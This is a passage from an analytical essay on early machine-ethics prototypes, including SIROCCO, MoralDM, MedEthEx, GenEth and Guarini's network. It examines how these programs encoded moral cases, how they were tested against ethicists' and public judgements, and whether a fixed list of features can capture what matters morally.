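A made-up example shows what this involves, using plain English in place of SIROCCO's notation. An engineer inspects a car park for its owner, who wants to sell it. She finds a crack in a beam and tells him. A buyer is waiting, so he asks her to leave the crack out of her report. His company provides most of her firm's work. She leaves it out, and the sale goes through. An encoder might write:

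1. The client hires the engineer to inspect a structure.
2. The engineer discovers a danger to the public.
3. The engineer informs the client of the danger.
4. The client instructs the engineer to withhold the information.
5. The engineer omits the danger from her report.
6. The client sells the structure.

The list omits the crack, the waiting buyer and the worry about losing the firm's main customer. It has to be general, because the case of another engineer's contaminated well will match the case of the cracked beam only if both are described as a danger to the public. But to write line 2, the encoder must first decide that the crack is a danger, so the encoder still has to resolve the open texture of "public safety".

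The order of the lines matters as much as their content. If the engineer finds the crack only after she has delivered her report, the people and events are much the same, but she has concealed nothing. The question becomes whether she must go back and tell the client.

A numbered list is also too simple for some facts. The engineer's duty to her client lasts as long as he employs her, so it overlaps with several of the events. The computer scientist James Allen had shown in 1983 that two stretches of time can be related in thirteen ways, such as one coming before, overlapping or falling within the other. Six facts form 15 pairs and twelve form 66, so an encoder who had to state the relation for each pair would soon lose patience or make mistakes.

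*Can temporal representation and reasoning make a difference in automated legal reasoning?* (McLaren and Ashley, 2011) describes how SIROCCO used temporal information and how it helped ordinary case enterers translate written cases into its representation. The program used the order of events to judge whether and how someone had violated a norm, and whether two cases were alike at a deeper level. But when McLaren and Ashley tested whether temporal information helped the program retrieve the right norms and cases, the results were negative.

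Timing can still be morally relevant despite that result, as the engineer's late discovery shows. A program can find the right provisions of a code without it, since both versions of her story would lead to the provision on public safety. But the result is evidence against recording everything that an ethicist might consider relevant. Encoders spent effort recording the timing in every case, and it did not improve the program's results at the stage the developers tested.

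### Linking a code to its facts

For a decided case, SIROCCO's encoding had to record both the chronology and how the board applied the provisions it cited from the engineers' code to particular facts. If the board had ruled on the car park, it might have tied the duty to put public safety first to lines 2 and 5, and the duty to serve the client faithfully to lines 1 and 4. It might also have explained why one duty outweighed the other.

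McLaren called this defining a principle extensionally, which means listing its instances. An intensional definition states a condition that something must meet, as when a dictionary defines a bachelor as an unmarried man. The board has applied the phrase "public safety" to many sets of facts, and a program can store these as an extensional definition. When a new problem contains facts that resemble some of them, the program retrieves the provision and the cases in which the board applied it.

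This is a clever way to handle open texture, because it uses the board's experience without requiring anyone to turn it into a rule. Each decided case also makes an abstract provision easier to apply. But if the board has never considered a certain kind of danger, the list contains nothing like it, and the program has no general definition to use instead.

The method also needs encoders to be consistent, because how similar two cases appear depends partly on how they were encoded. One person might write that the engineer "omits" a danger and another that she "conceals" it, or one might record the sale as a separate event while the other stops at the report. Such differences could make similar cases look different. SIROCCO's developers built a web tool for entering cases, which made the encodings somewhat more consistent. They also tested how sensitive the first stage of retrieval was to small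 variations in a case's description. A tool can keep encoders to the same vocabulary, but they must still choose which events to include in the chronology and how generally to describe them.

### How far the board's opinions could go

McLaren and Ashley built SIROCCO from printed volumes of NSPE opinions covering 1958 to 1996. At the board's average rate of about nine opinions a year, those volumes would have held roughly 350, a little over half of the more than 650 that NSPE now offers in a searchable database. SIROCCO's case base could have reached about 350 cases only if they had encoded every opinion, including the links from provisions to facts.

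Many of the older opinions are also out of date. On its *Board of Ethical Review Cases* page, NSPE warns that opinions from before 1980 are for historical purposes only and may no longer be valid, because the code and the law have changed. In 1978, for example, the United States Supreme Court struck down NSPE's ban on competitive bidding. Leaving out everything before 1980 would have reduced the 350 opinions to about 150.

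Changes to a profession's code of ethics especially affect a program that defines principles by their past applications. An engineer can read a rewritten provision and start using it the same day. In SIROCCO's case base, the provision would still be linked to facts that the board had judged under the old wording, and a person would have to review the links and decide which still held. So the work of encoding continues even after every available opinion has been entered.

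### Why SIROCCO gives no verdict

McLaren wanted SIROCCO to predict which facts, principles and past cases an experienced person would consider important in analysing a new problem. This was a more modest goal than reaching its own decisions. SIROCCO could have done that using the board's decisions, for example by retrieving the five most similar cases and reporting whether the board had found the engineer's conduct ethical in most of them.

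*Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* gives several reasons for caution. Ethical principles are too abstract for a program to apply by formal deduction, so logicians' preferred tools are of little use. The beliefs people bring to moral decisions vary widely, are not fully understood, and are often tied to religion. A program that gave verdicts would have to settle these matters or ignore them. McLaren was less free than the Andersons to choose dilemmas on which ethicists agree, because the board ruled on whatever cases it received.

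A poor encoding also does less harm when the system retrieves cases. One wrong score can reverse MedEthEx's advice, whereas SIROCCO's encoding only has to be good enough to find the right opinions. The engineer can then read them in full, including the details that the encoder left out. She may notice that the engineer in the board's case had found a beam about to collapse, while the beam in her own case is sound for another ten years. If the program had counted verdicts instead, she would not have seen that difference.

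But an engineer who sees three opinions in favour of disclosure and none in favour of confidentiality has received a strong hint, whatever the program's developers intended. A reading list is also little help to anyone who wants a machine that acts ethically without supervision. And someone must still encode the user's problem before SIROCCO can search. The intended users were engineers and students, many of whom might have found it quicker to look up "public safety" in the board's index.

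### MoralDM and simplified English

MoralDM, developed by a group at Northwestern University, takes a dilemma in simplified English. Its natural language system uses a large existing knowledge base to turn the sentences into formal statements. Truth-Teller's developers had to write out their own 80 relationships, whereas MoralDM's developers could draw much of their vocabulary from concepts that other people had already defined for general use.

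Someone still had to simplify the English. A psychologist might write, "A runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one." This sentence contains two conditions and two outcomes that cannot both happen. A simplified version might read, "A trolley is moving towards five people. A man can turn the trolley. If he turns it, it will kill one person." The writer's decisions could affect the answer. The last sentence makes the trolley the cause of the death, whereas "he will kill one person" would make the man the cause, and many people judge the two descriptions differently.

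A case can therefore be tailored in the paraphrase rather than in the notation. This is an improvement because anyone who can read English can compare the paraphrase with the original and object to it, while few people could have spotted a slanted entry in Truth-Teller's semantic network. The language system also serves some of the purpose of SIROCCO's web tool. It applies the same rules to every sentence, so two people who submit the same paraphrase should get the same encoding, though they may paraphrase the case differently.

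The model also needed knowledge specific to moral reasoning. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) designed *MoralDM* to reproduce psychological findings about two modes of reasoning. In the utilitarian mode people weigh outcomes, and in the deontological mode they follow duties or prohibitions even when the outcome is worse. Which mode they use depends largely on whether the dilemma involves a sacred value, something people refuse to trade for secular goods. For example, a farmer who would sell his other fields may refuse any price for the one where his parents are buried.

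Dehghani and colleagues model this difference with qualitative reasoning based on orders of magnitude. Their representation records whether two quantities are roughly comparable or so far apart that the smaller hardly counts, so the encoder doesn't have to invent precise numbers of the kind that MedEthEx requires. But sacred values differ between cultures, as the group stresses, so someone has to find out what the people being modelled hold sacred and put it into the program, and moving MoralDM to another country would take more than translating the dilemmas.

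MoralDM applies rules from first principles and also compares a new dilemma with a resolved one, looking for the same pattern of relations. A dilemma about a dam that threatens a village might match one about a trolley that threatens workers, because in both a person can save many by an act that kills a few. For MoralDM, the supply of cases was limited because a dilemma is useful as a test only if psychologists have put it to people and recorded their answers.

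Reasoning by analogy also had a scaling problem, separate from the difficulty of encoding cases. Blass and Forbus, in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (2015), point out that MoralDM matches a new dilemma against every case it knows. This hardly matters with a few dozen cases, but they argue that it would be computationally intractable with as many as a person accumulates in a lifetime. They also argue that it would be implausible as a model of the human mind, since moral judgement is fast and people do not run through everything they remember.

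*Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* extends MoralDM with MAC/FAC, an existing model of how people are reminded of one thing by another. MAC/FAC first makes a quick comparison between the new case and each stored one, based on the kinds of things their descriptions contain. It then runs the slower match of relations on only the few best candidates. If three of 10,000 cases survive the first stage, the program makes three full matches where the original MoralDM would have made 10,000. The paper also explores generalisations, which merge similar cases into one description of what they share. A generalisation is quicker to search than the cases behind it, but merging may lose details found in only one case.

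Blass and Forbus were preparing for a human-scale collection of cases, which nobody in machine ethics had yet encoded. Their remedy also makes the choice of vocabulary more important, because a case that fails the quick first comparison never reaches the careful one. The stories of a lawyer with a client and a coach with an over-age player share few concepts. Truth-Teller found the similarity because its developers had classified both men's reasons under fairness, and because someone had already paired the two cases.

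## How the prototypes were tested and whose agreement they relied on

Developers can tailor the cases they encode themselves, so a convincing test needs correct answers from outside the project and, ideally, an outside encoder. The projects behind Truth-Teller, SIROCCO, MoralDM and GenEth all used outside answers or outside judges, but they prepared the test cases themselves.

| Program | What the developers compared it with | Who prepared the test cases | How an encoding error could come to light |
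|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller | Grades from professional ethicists | The developers | An ethicist objects to a reason in the written comparison |
| SIROCCO | Provisions and cases cited by the engineers' board | Case enterers using the project's tools | The program misses something the board cited |
| MoralDM | Ordinary people's recorded answers | The researchers simplified the English, and a language system encoded it | The program and most people choose differently |
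| GenEth | Ethicists' answers to the same questions | The project team | An ethicist rejects the program's verdict |

### Grades, citations and recorded answers

A noted expert assessed an early version of Truth-Teller, and five professional ethicists later graded its comparisons. McLaren and Ashley drew the twenty pairs of cases at random, so they could not pick ones that made the program look good, but they had encoded every case in the pool. The ethicists judged how good each comparison was and did not have to agree about what Victor or Terry should do, which is an advantage in a subject where people rarely agree on verdicts.

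The grading could also expose some encoding errors, since a reader would probably notice an odd reason in the program's text. A missing reason is harder to spot because the reader has to think of it unprompted. A low grade alone does not show whether the encoding, the hierarchy of reasons or the comparison procedure was at fault, so the ethicists' written complaints were more useful than their grades for diagnosing errors.

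The board's opinions cite the provisions and earlier cases they rely on, so SIROCCO's developers used those citations as the standard for judging what the program retrieved. They also compared the program with other retrieval methods. These baselines matter because a simple search for "public safety" would find some of the board's citations without any encoded chronology. Such tests can show whether a part of the encoding is worth the effort, and in testing retrieval the developers found no benefit from the information about timing.

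The board's citations are an imperfect standard, however, because the board has no reason to cite every relevant precedent. A program that finds a good one the board left out loses marks for it. The test also used facts that the board had already selected, and the board knew its decision when it published them. An engineer with a current problem has to pick the relevant facts out of everything that happened on the job, and the test could not show how well she would do this.

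Dehghani and colleagues compared MoralDM's choices with the answers people had given in psychology experiments. Psychologists had written the dilemmas and collected the answers for their own purposes, so MoralDM's developers controlled neither, but they did control the paraphrasing of the dilemmas into simplified English. *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), describes MoralDM's input processing as only partly automated. If the language system misread a sentence and this changed the program's choice, the error would show up as a mismatch with the human answers. A slanted paraphrase would be more likely to produce a match, because the person writing it could look up how people had answered.

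### GenEth against five ethicists

Anderson and Anderson call their test of GenEth an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal for judging whether a machine is intelligent. In their version, the program passes if it picks the same action as an ethicist in a significant number of dilemmas. They wrote 28 questions in four domains: reminding patients about medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered all 28, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 per cent) matched the program's.

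One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Of the other four, two disagreed with it on three questions each, one on four and one on seven. Without the project's ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent, still far above the 50 per cent or so expected from guessing between two actions.

The Andersons point out that the program's answer had majority support on every question, and they take this as evidence of a consensus. But on six questions, that majority depended on the project's own ethicist. The 17 dissenting answers fell on 11 questions, with never more than two on the same question, so six questions must have drawn two dissenters each and five must have drawn one. The project's ethicist never dissented, so the four outside ethicists split evenly on the six questions with two dissenters.

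Of the 28 questions, 17 were also training cases. GenEth's learning method guarantees that its rule fits the training cases, so those 17 questions tested whether other ethicists accepted the verdicts the team had entered. Only the other 11 tested whether the program could generalise, and the 88 per cent agreement figure covers all 28.

For driving, the team used all six training cases and added two questions. In one, a driver is slightly over the speed limit. In the other, a driver alone in a car has a bale of hay ahead in the lane and starts to brake. A version in which the driver did not brake would have exposed the contradiction in the driving rule.

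The ethicists answered questions put in words, so their answers could reveal a wrong score if it changed the program's verdict. But a disagreement could also come from a faulty rule, or from an ethicist who understood the case and held a different view. A count of matches does not distinguish these causes. The Andersons expected to raise agreement by rewording the questions to "more pointedly reflect the ethical features involved". Some rewording may be fair, since a vague question can mislead, but it would also bring the questions closer to the encoding and make ethicists less likely to notice what the encoding left out.

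### A small and scattered field

Some of these tests were poor, but most of the field did less. Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, followed up the authors they found, and ended with 49 papers describing 48 systems. More than half of the authors offered no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few worked examples whose results looked reasonable. W.D. had no evaluation. The rest were split about evenly between tests and formal proofs, and a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. The survey lists six systems that their developers tested against experts, including Truth-Teller, SIROCCO, MedEthEx and GenEth.

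Only 27 per cent of the systems processed their input automatically, and the rest needed someone to prepare it by hand. Fewer still could take in a case as a person would describe it, because some of the automatic systems were robots or simulated robots that took their input from sensors. Around 30 per cent of all systems took input in language, but the survey includes structured language in that figure as well as ordinary prose.

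Authors rarely published their code, although the Andersons offered GenEth as a free download. The field had few data sets, no benchmarks and no agreement on what counted as correct output. Fewer than one system in five let users give feedback on its decisions.

Five years later, Zhong and colleagues still list the evaluation of ethical programs among five significant open questions. They also name six earlier surveys, all published since 2018, even though the field has few systems. The source of the judgements has changed more. Of the works they list as drawing on examples, three took them from experts and nine from the general public, and all nine date from 2018 or later. The selection is not exhaustive, but it suggests that researchers who wanted large numbers of cases mostly stopped asking ethicists for them.

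The two surveys support the idea that the programs stayed small because the field was small too. The 48 systems appeared over about 25 years, or roughly two a year. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe separate clusters of scholars who confirm one another's assumptions and communicate little with the rest. A field takes many years to build a large case base, and because these groups shared so little code and data, each more or less had to start again.

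But a lack of resources was only part of the problem. According to the same survey, the work needs no expensive equipment, and anyone with a computer can contribute. The size of the field explains why so few people were encoding cases, but not why every case needed a person to encode it or why the finished encoding was of so little use to anyone else. Hand-coding also made the fragmentation worse. MedEthEx used duty scores and SIROCCO used chronologies, so neither program could use the other's cases unless someone went back to the original descriptions and encoded them again. If the programs had been able to read plain text, even a scattered field could have pooled its cases.

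### Why the Andersons wanted agreement first

One reason the Andersons kept the scope narrow is that they contend machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree about what is right. On this view, a program that covers only cases on which ethicists agree already covers everything it should. They also suggest that machine ethics should help determine how far autonomous systems may interact with people at all, so machines would have to stay out of any domain on which ethicists could not agree.

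This would be very restrictive if ethicists agreed about little. The Andersons reject the relativist view that value judgements hold only for a society or an individual, and claim that most ethicists do too. They base their hopes of consensus on the idea that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. That seems plausible, since many people would forgive a son who hid a grim diagnosis from his mother, but few would want her pill dispenser to be free to do the same. Where ethicists do disagree, GenEth can show whether they see different features in a case, assign different degrees to those features or weigh them differently, which gives the ethicists something definite to discuss.

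Tolmeijer and colleagues partly agree, writing that in many domains hard dilemmas seldom arise and that experts and the public largely agree on what counts as adequate behaviour. But they add that experts are sometimes deeply divided on fundamental moral issues, and that some philosophers doubt whether ethicists have any special expertise.

GenEth's test gives mixed support to the Andersons' expectation. The ethicists agreed more clearly about medication reminders, search and rescue, and driving than about refused treatment. The Andersons respond that refused treatment is so ethically sensitive that an autonomous system is unlikely to be used for it anyway. Yet they had built MedEthEx on this dilemma, after choosing medicine because they saw more agreement there than in other fields. Apparently, even people who have worked on a dilemma for years find it hard to predict where ethicists will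 agree.

Keeping machines out of disputed cases is also difficult, because not acting has moral consequences too. Tolmeijer and colleagues raise this objection, comparing it to the difference between active and passive euthanasia. They add that people would forgo benefits, such as the reduction in traffic accidents that self-driving cars could bring. In the Andersons' prototypes, doing nothing is often one of the two options. A car that stays out leaves the driver in control, and a medication robot that stays out does not remind the patient. Handing the decision to a person is usually sensible, but the medication robot's disputed cases are sometimes about whether to call a person.

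The restriction also fits poorly with an earlier aim. The Andersons had wanted an ethical theory that would determine what to do in any dilemma and match the intuitions of expert ethicists. No theory can do both where the experts' intuitions conflict.

### Does the method assume its answer?

In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock, who describe their expertise as ethics and not computing, question the use of agreed verdicts. The Andersons prefer Ross's duties to a single principle partly because duties allow for needed exceptions. Lucas and Comstock suspect that this begs the question by assuming the exceptions people make in everyday moral judgement are justified. They argue that whether these exceptions are justified is an open problem for a theory to resolve. The Andersons treat the experts' verdict on the patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic as a fact that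 any rule must fit, but a utilitarian might think the experts are wrong.

Anderson and Anderson say that theories with a single absolute duty have been shown to have exceptions, and they note that defenders of Ross's approach think it intuitively obvious in particular cases which duty should prevail. This will not persuade someone who distrusts those intuitions. Lucas and Comstock explain EthEl's choice by adding up its duty scores, but the program's rule does not add them. This mistake does not affect their objection, which is about where the verdicts come from.

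Lucas and Comstock propose a future program called HedonMed, which would look for actions that bring about enough welfare for everyone affected. It would normally respect a patient's autonomy, since feeling in control of one's life is part of living well, but on rare occasions it would override even a fully autonomous decision. It might well press the patient in MedEthEx's first training case to reconsider, although Lucas and Comstock leave aside how much weight religious views should carry. The verdict on that case settles nine of the 18 possible cases, so if the Andersons had consulted two committed utilitarians, they might have found no agreed answer for those nine.

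Even HedonMed would rely partly on consensus. Lucas and Comstock would set its starting values from expert judgements, because they see nowhere else to begin, and they expect doctors to abandon a program whose recommendations few professionals can accept. But they reject expert agreement as the justification for an answer and as a permanent limit on what a program may conclude. HedonMed would also make the encoding problem much worse, because it would need all the necessary information about a patient's physical and psychological state, as well as data on other people. They acknowledge that it requires technology that does not yet exist.

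### Can anyone benchmark ethics?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, go further and argue that it is impossible to build a benchmark for whether a system is ethical. A benchmark combines a data set with a metric, and it needs a correct answer to each question. A benchmark for ethics therefore assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and also assumes that people can find out what those facts are. Philosophers dispute this. Non-cognitivists hold that a moral claim, like an exclamation, is neither true nor false, and error theorists hold that all moral claims are false.

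LaCroix and Luccioni argue that a high score against a set of human answers shows that a program agrees with those people, but not that it is right. They also consider it a category mistake to use philosophers' dilemmas as test questions, because philosophers design them to have no right answer.

The point about opinions applies directly to GenEth, whose 88 per cent measures agreement with five people. It applies less to the other programs. MoralDM was supposed to reproduce people's choices, so their answers were the right standard for it. The engineers' board's citations are a matter of record, whether or not there are moral facts. The objection to dilemmas mostly doesn't apply to the Andersons' work, since they looked for cases with an agreed answer. The argument from metaethics shows only that researchers are not entitled to assume moral realism, which is much weaker than showing that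 a benchmark is impossible.

LaCroix and Luccioni also make an argument that holds even if there are moral facts. Machine-learning researchers describe a long tail of rare situations, too numerous for any data set to cover. A chess program that meets an unfamiliar position can at worst lose the game, but a program that makes moral decisions could harm someone. Testing is still useful, just as people test bridges and drugs without trying every condition, but a good score on familiar cases is weak evidence about brittleness. GenEth's test had 28 questions, 17 of them from the system's training set, so it covered almost none of the long tail.

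### Where the hard cases go

The Andersons state that their method requires cases with an agreed resolution. A case that divides ethicists has no agreed verdict to train on, so it drops out of training. It tends to drop out of testing too, because the tester has nothing to compare with the program's answer. GenEth's test did include a few disputed cases, where the Andersons counted a three-to-two vote as agreement.

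Suppose a hospital sees 100 treatment refusals, and ethicists would agree on what to do in 70 of them. A program that gives the right advice in 66 of those 70 scores 94 per cent on a test made up of agreed cases. The other 30 cases don't affect the score, but the program will advise on them too if the hospital relies on it.

Nothing in MedEthEx or GenEth prevents their use on disputed cases. MedEthEx's rule returns an answer for all 18 combinations of scores, and GenEth's rules also extend well beyond their training cases. The Andersons regard verdicts on untested cases as provisional, but neither program can report that ethicists disagree. LaCroix and Luccioni describe a similar gap in machine-learning classifiers, which usually have no way to answer "I don't know". Whoever installs a program therefore has to recognise disputed cases without its help and keep it from being used on them.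 The Andersons mention a possible improvement, attaching a degree of certainty to each part of a rule according to how large a majority supported the training cases behind it. This might let some disputed cases into training with a warning attached.

Cases that ethicists agree on are probably also the easiest to encode. Ethicists often agree because the description states facts that are hard to establish in practice, such as that the patient understands the consequences, that his beliefs are long-standing, and that the drug would save his life. On a real ward, a doctor has to establish each of these, perhaps in ten minutes with the family in the room. A program can therefore do well on the written cases even if two doctors would often encode the same patient differently.

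Disagreement among ethicists does not explain why the programs held so few cases. GenEth had 17 training cases across four domains. Six were about driving, where the Andersons considered the consensus particularly clear. Ethicists could presumably have agreed on many more driving cases, such as one in which the driver has fallen asleep at the wheel. The Andersons stopped long before they ran out of cases ethicists would agree on, partly because their learning method needs few examples. The need for agreement influenced which dilemmas they chose more than how many cases they used.

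## Whether a fixed list of features can capture what matters morally

More encoders or wider agreement among ethicists would have given the prototypes more cases, but would not have helped with a case that depends on a fact the encoding has no feature for. Some philosophers think any fixed list of features will leave out some facts of this kind. If they are right, labour can't be the only reason these programs stayed small.

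### Two patients with the same six numbers

In MedEthEx's first training case, a patient refuses, for religious reasons, an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. Suppose his infection is in a wound and cannot spread. Then suppose a second patient refuses the same antibiotic for the same reasons, but has a lung infection that could spread to anyone who shares a room with him.

| Patient and action | Autonomy | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence |
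|---|---|---|---|
| Wound infection: accept the refusal | +2 | -2 | -2 |
| Lung infection: accept the refusal | +2 | -2 | -2 |
| Wound infection: try again | -1 | +2 | +2 |
| Lung infection: try again | -1 | +2 | +2 |

The scores match because all three duties concern only the patient, so the program advises the doctor to accept both refusals. Anderson and colleagues justify the verdict on their training case by saying that the patient should control decisions about his own body. That justification is much weaker when other people could catch the disease. Given only these two options, most doctors would probably want to talk to the second man again.

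The same thing can happen with any encoding. Call the encoding *e* and the rule *f*, so that the program's verdict on a case *x* is *f*(*e*(*x*)). If *e*(*x*) = *e*(*y*), the program gives *x* and *y* the same verdict, whatever *f* is. If the right verdicts differ, the program must get at least one of them wrong. A learning algorithm only chooses *f*, so neither a better algorithm nor more examples can separate two cases with the same encoding.

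These collisions put a ceiling on accuracy. A rule gives one verdict for each vector (the list of numbers that encodes a case), so the best it can do is to give the verdict that is right for most of the cases sharing that vector:

highest possible accuracy = Σ (number of cases with the commonest right verdict for a vector) ÷ (number of all cases),

summed over the vectors. If 100 refusals share the scores above and five of the patients are infectious, no rule can be right about more than 95. In an outbreak, with 60 infectious patients out of 100, the ceiling drops to 60 per cent. MedEthEx's actual rule, which accepts every free refusal, would then be right about only 40. The program is the same in both situations, so a good test result from one hospital may mean little in another.

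Collisions also help to explain why brittle programs fail without warning. A developer could make MedEthEx raise an alarm whenever a case's scores were far from those of its training cases. The alarm would detect unusual combinations of known features. But the man with the lung infection would not set it off, because nobody encoded the feature that makes him unusual, and his scores are identical to those of a training case.

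He also clearly falls within the program's domain, because he is a competent adult who has refused a recommended treatment. Ross's theory would have covered him too, since its duty is to cause the least harm to anyone, and even Jeremy requires input about everyone affected. The developers left other people out when they defined harm and benefit for this one dilemma.

### What it costs to add a duty

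The obvious repair is to add a fourth duty, to protect other people. Subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting would then give (+3, -4, -4, -4) for the man with the lung infection and (+3, -4, -4, 0) for the man with the wound. The two cases would no longer have identical values, so a learner could find a rule that separates them.

But the four stored training cases have no entry for the new duty, so someone has to go back to the original stories and score both actions in each, which takes eight numbers. For the cancer patient and the man with the facial growth, this takes a few seconds. The first story is harder because it describes the infection as probably fatal but doesn't mention whether it can spread. The second involves a virus, which raises the same question. The person scoring the cases must ask whoever wrote them or make an assumption. Entering 0 everywhere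 would be quick, but it would mean assuming that none of these patients endangered anyone else.

Adding danger to others as a feature also means that the existing verdicts cover a smaller share of the possible cases. With three levels of danger (none, some and severe), the 18 possible cases become 54. The first training case used to decide all nine fully autonomous refusals. There are now 27 of these, and it decides only the nine in which nobody else is at risk. An ethicist has to judge new cases to cover the other 18 refusals.

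The work of adding features grows quickly as the case base gets larger. Suppose one new case in 20 requires a new feature, and the developers re-read every stored case each time they add one. By the time they have 1,000 cases, they will have added 50 features and done about 25,000 re-readings, or 25 per case. The total would be much lower if the list of features soon stopped growing, which depends partly on how regular moral reasons are.

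### Features that change sides

Moral particularism is the view that moral judgement does not depend on having a suitable stock of principles. Jonathan Dancy, its best-known defender, argues for it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. He starts with reasons in general. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Reasons for action vary too. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but can count in its favour for a protester who thinks the law should stay out of private life.

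Dancy calls this variability the holism of reasons. He then argues that moral reasons work like other reasons, because it would be strange if morality had its own logic and because nobody can say with confidence which reasons are the moral ones. He concludes that a feature that makes one action better can make another worse and make no difference to a third. For example, it would be considerate to wipe the sweat from a torturer's brow, but Dancy thinks this gives nobody any reason to do it, not even a weak reason that the victim's suffering outweighs.

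MedEthEx's learner relies on the assumption that a larger advantage on any duty never counts against an action. If Dancy is right, this does not always hold, and each of the learner's four examples establishes much less than it seemed to. He thinks a past case can show what might matter in a new one, but that we still have to look at the new case to see whether it does. SIROCCO fits this view better than MedEthEx because it leaves the judgement to the engineer.

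In practice, a human encoder makes this less of a problem. An ethicist scoring the torturer's case could enter 0 for the kindness. MedEthEx handles autonomy in much this way, since the doctor considers what might make a refusal less than free before the program receives a score. Particularism is therefore a more serious objection to a program that scores features by a fixed conversion than to one whose scores come from a person who has looked at the whole case, though that person is then doing the work that requires moral sensitivity.

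### What generalists reply

Generalists hold that moral judgement depends on principles. They can answer a collision by adding the missing feature, as GenEth's users do, and there should always be one to add. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), philosophers who disagree about the nature of morality typically accept supervenience, the claim that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral way. So if two colliding cases have different right verdicts, some non-moral fact distinguishes them, and an encoder could record it.

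But supervenience does not guarantee that these facts will fit on a short list. An encoding that recorded everything about every case would avoid collisions by giving each case a different encoding, so a program could learn little from one case about another. Both sides in the debate generally agree that a complete table of descriptions and verdicts would not count as a set of moral principles. It would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing.

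Richard Holton takes a position between the two camps. He holds that a principle explains each moral truth, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. He also suggests that a sound principle contains a hidden clause, "that's it". For example, if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong. A program with a fixed list of features in effect adds this clause to every vector, and the clause is false for the man with the lung infection. If Holton is right, GenEth's users could repair each failure as it turned up but would never finish.

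Generalists can also build the exceptions into the principles. They can say that a promise is a reason to act if the act is not immoral and nobody extracted the promise by force. Dancy objects that the list of conditions has no obvious end. This matters a good deal for a program, because someone has to fill in an entry for every condition in each case. Dancy also objects that the absence of force is not itself a reason to keep a promise and only enables the promise to be a reason. This hardly matters for a program, because a rule can use a fact whether philosophers call it a reason or an enabling condition.

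Some generalists accept holism but deny that it supports particularism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Väyrynen argues, as do McKeever and Ridge, that there may still be a rule for when a feature stops counting in favour of an act or starts counting against it. Kant can be read this way. The happiness an act would bring someone arguably counts in its favour if that happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. A program could represent such a pattern if its vectors included both the feature and whatever changes how it counts. MedEthEx's learning algorithm could not find the pattern, because it was built on the assumption that each feature always counts in the same direction, but many other learning algorithms could.

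So holism by itself rules out one way of learning from features, but not the use of a fixed list. Dancy answers that if reasons are holistic, any true moral principles would be "cosmic accidents". A program that relied on an accidental regularity would still give the right verdicts wherever the regularity held, but developers would have little reason to trust that regularity beyond the cases they had checked.

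A generalist can reply more modestly that only basic reasons always count the same way. Keeping in lane, one of GenEth's driving features, usually counts in favour of an action, but not when roadworks have left the old markings pointing at a barrier. The generalist can say that lane-keeping matters only because it protects people, and that protecting people always counts. Weak particularism, which Garrett Cullity discusses in Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, similarly allows that some considerations change direction while others never do. Developers who took this view would try to encode only the features that never change direction. Their list would be shorter and more stable but harder to fill in, because a camera can detect a lane marking much more easily than danger.

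In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) questions whether particularism leaves any clear idea of a reason. Particularists deny that anyone can state in finite terms when a feature gives a reason or how reasons combine into a verdict. Berker argues that if no finite rule combines reasons, it is hard to say what it means for something to "count in favour" of an action. If he is right, particularists must either give up talk of reasons or accept such a rule. MedEthEx's four-line principle is a small example of one. Berker's argument does not show that the rule for morality as a whole is short enough for anyone to write down or for a program to learn.

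### Guarini's network

In 1999 Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. A neural network learns by adjusting the strength of many connections between simple units, so nobody has to write moral rules into it. The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested the suggestion in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006), which describes a small network that classifies cases of killing and letting die as permissible or impermissible.

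Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, reports that Guarini trained the network on 22 cases and then ran it on another 38. In one training case, Jack kills Jill and saves innocent lives, which the network should classify as permissible. In another, he kills her and makes a lot of money, which it should classify as impermissible. According to Wallach, the network was relatively good at classifying the cases but could become biased for or against one sex unless the training set contained exactly matching cases for Jack and Jill. This is the reverse of a collision, because the encoding included a difference that should not matter.

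Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, explains the format for a later version. In each case, one person kills another or allows the other to die, usually from one or more motives or with one or more consequences. The network receives each phrase as its own string of numbers rather than as words, one phrase at a time, while "context units" store the results so far. The target output is 1 for permissible and -1 for impermissible.

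By then the vocabulary contained two people, two actions, six motives and eight consequences, and Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. If motives and consequences could be combined freely, these 18 phrases would describe 65,536 different cases, and Guarini's 326 cases would be about one in 200 of them. A short list of features can therefore generate many cases without widening the domain. None of these cases could include the fact that Jack is six years old, or that Jill had promised to look after him.

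The phrases also contain a good deal of moral judgement. Someone who encodes a killing as "in self defense" or "to defend the innocent" has already decided who the aggressor was and who was innocent. The network learned to combine such descriptions, but Guarini had to supply the descriptions and the right answers. He calls the later version "toy-like".

Guarini's training method also makes the later version a doubtful example of learning without principles. The network learned much better when it received a target verdict after each part of a case as well as at the end, and some versions could not learn at all without these intermediate verdicts. With them, the network receives a verdict on "Jill kills Jack" before it processes the detail that she acted in self-defence. Training it to classify a killing with no further details as impermissible comes close to teaching it that killing counts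 against an action.

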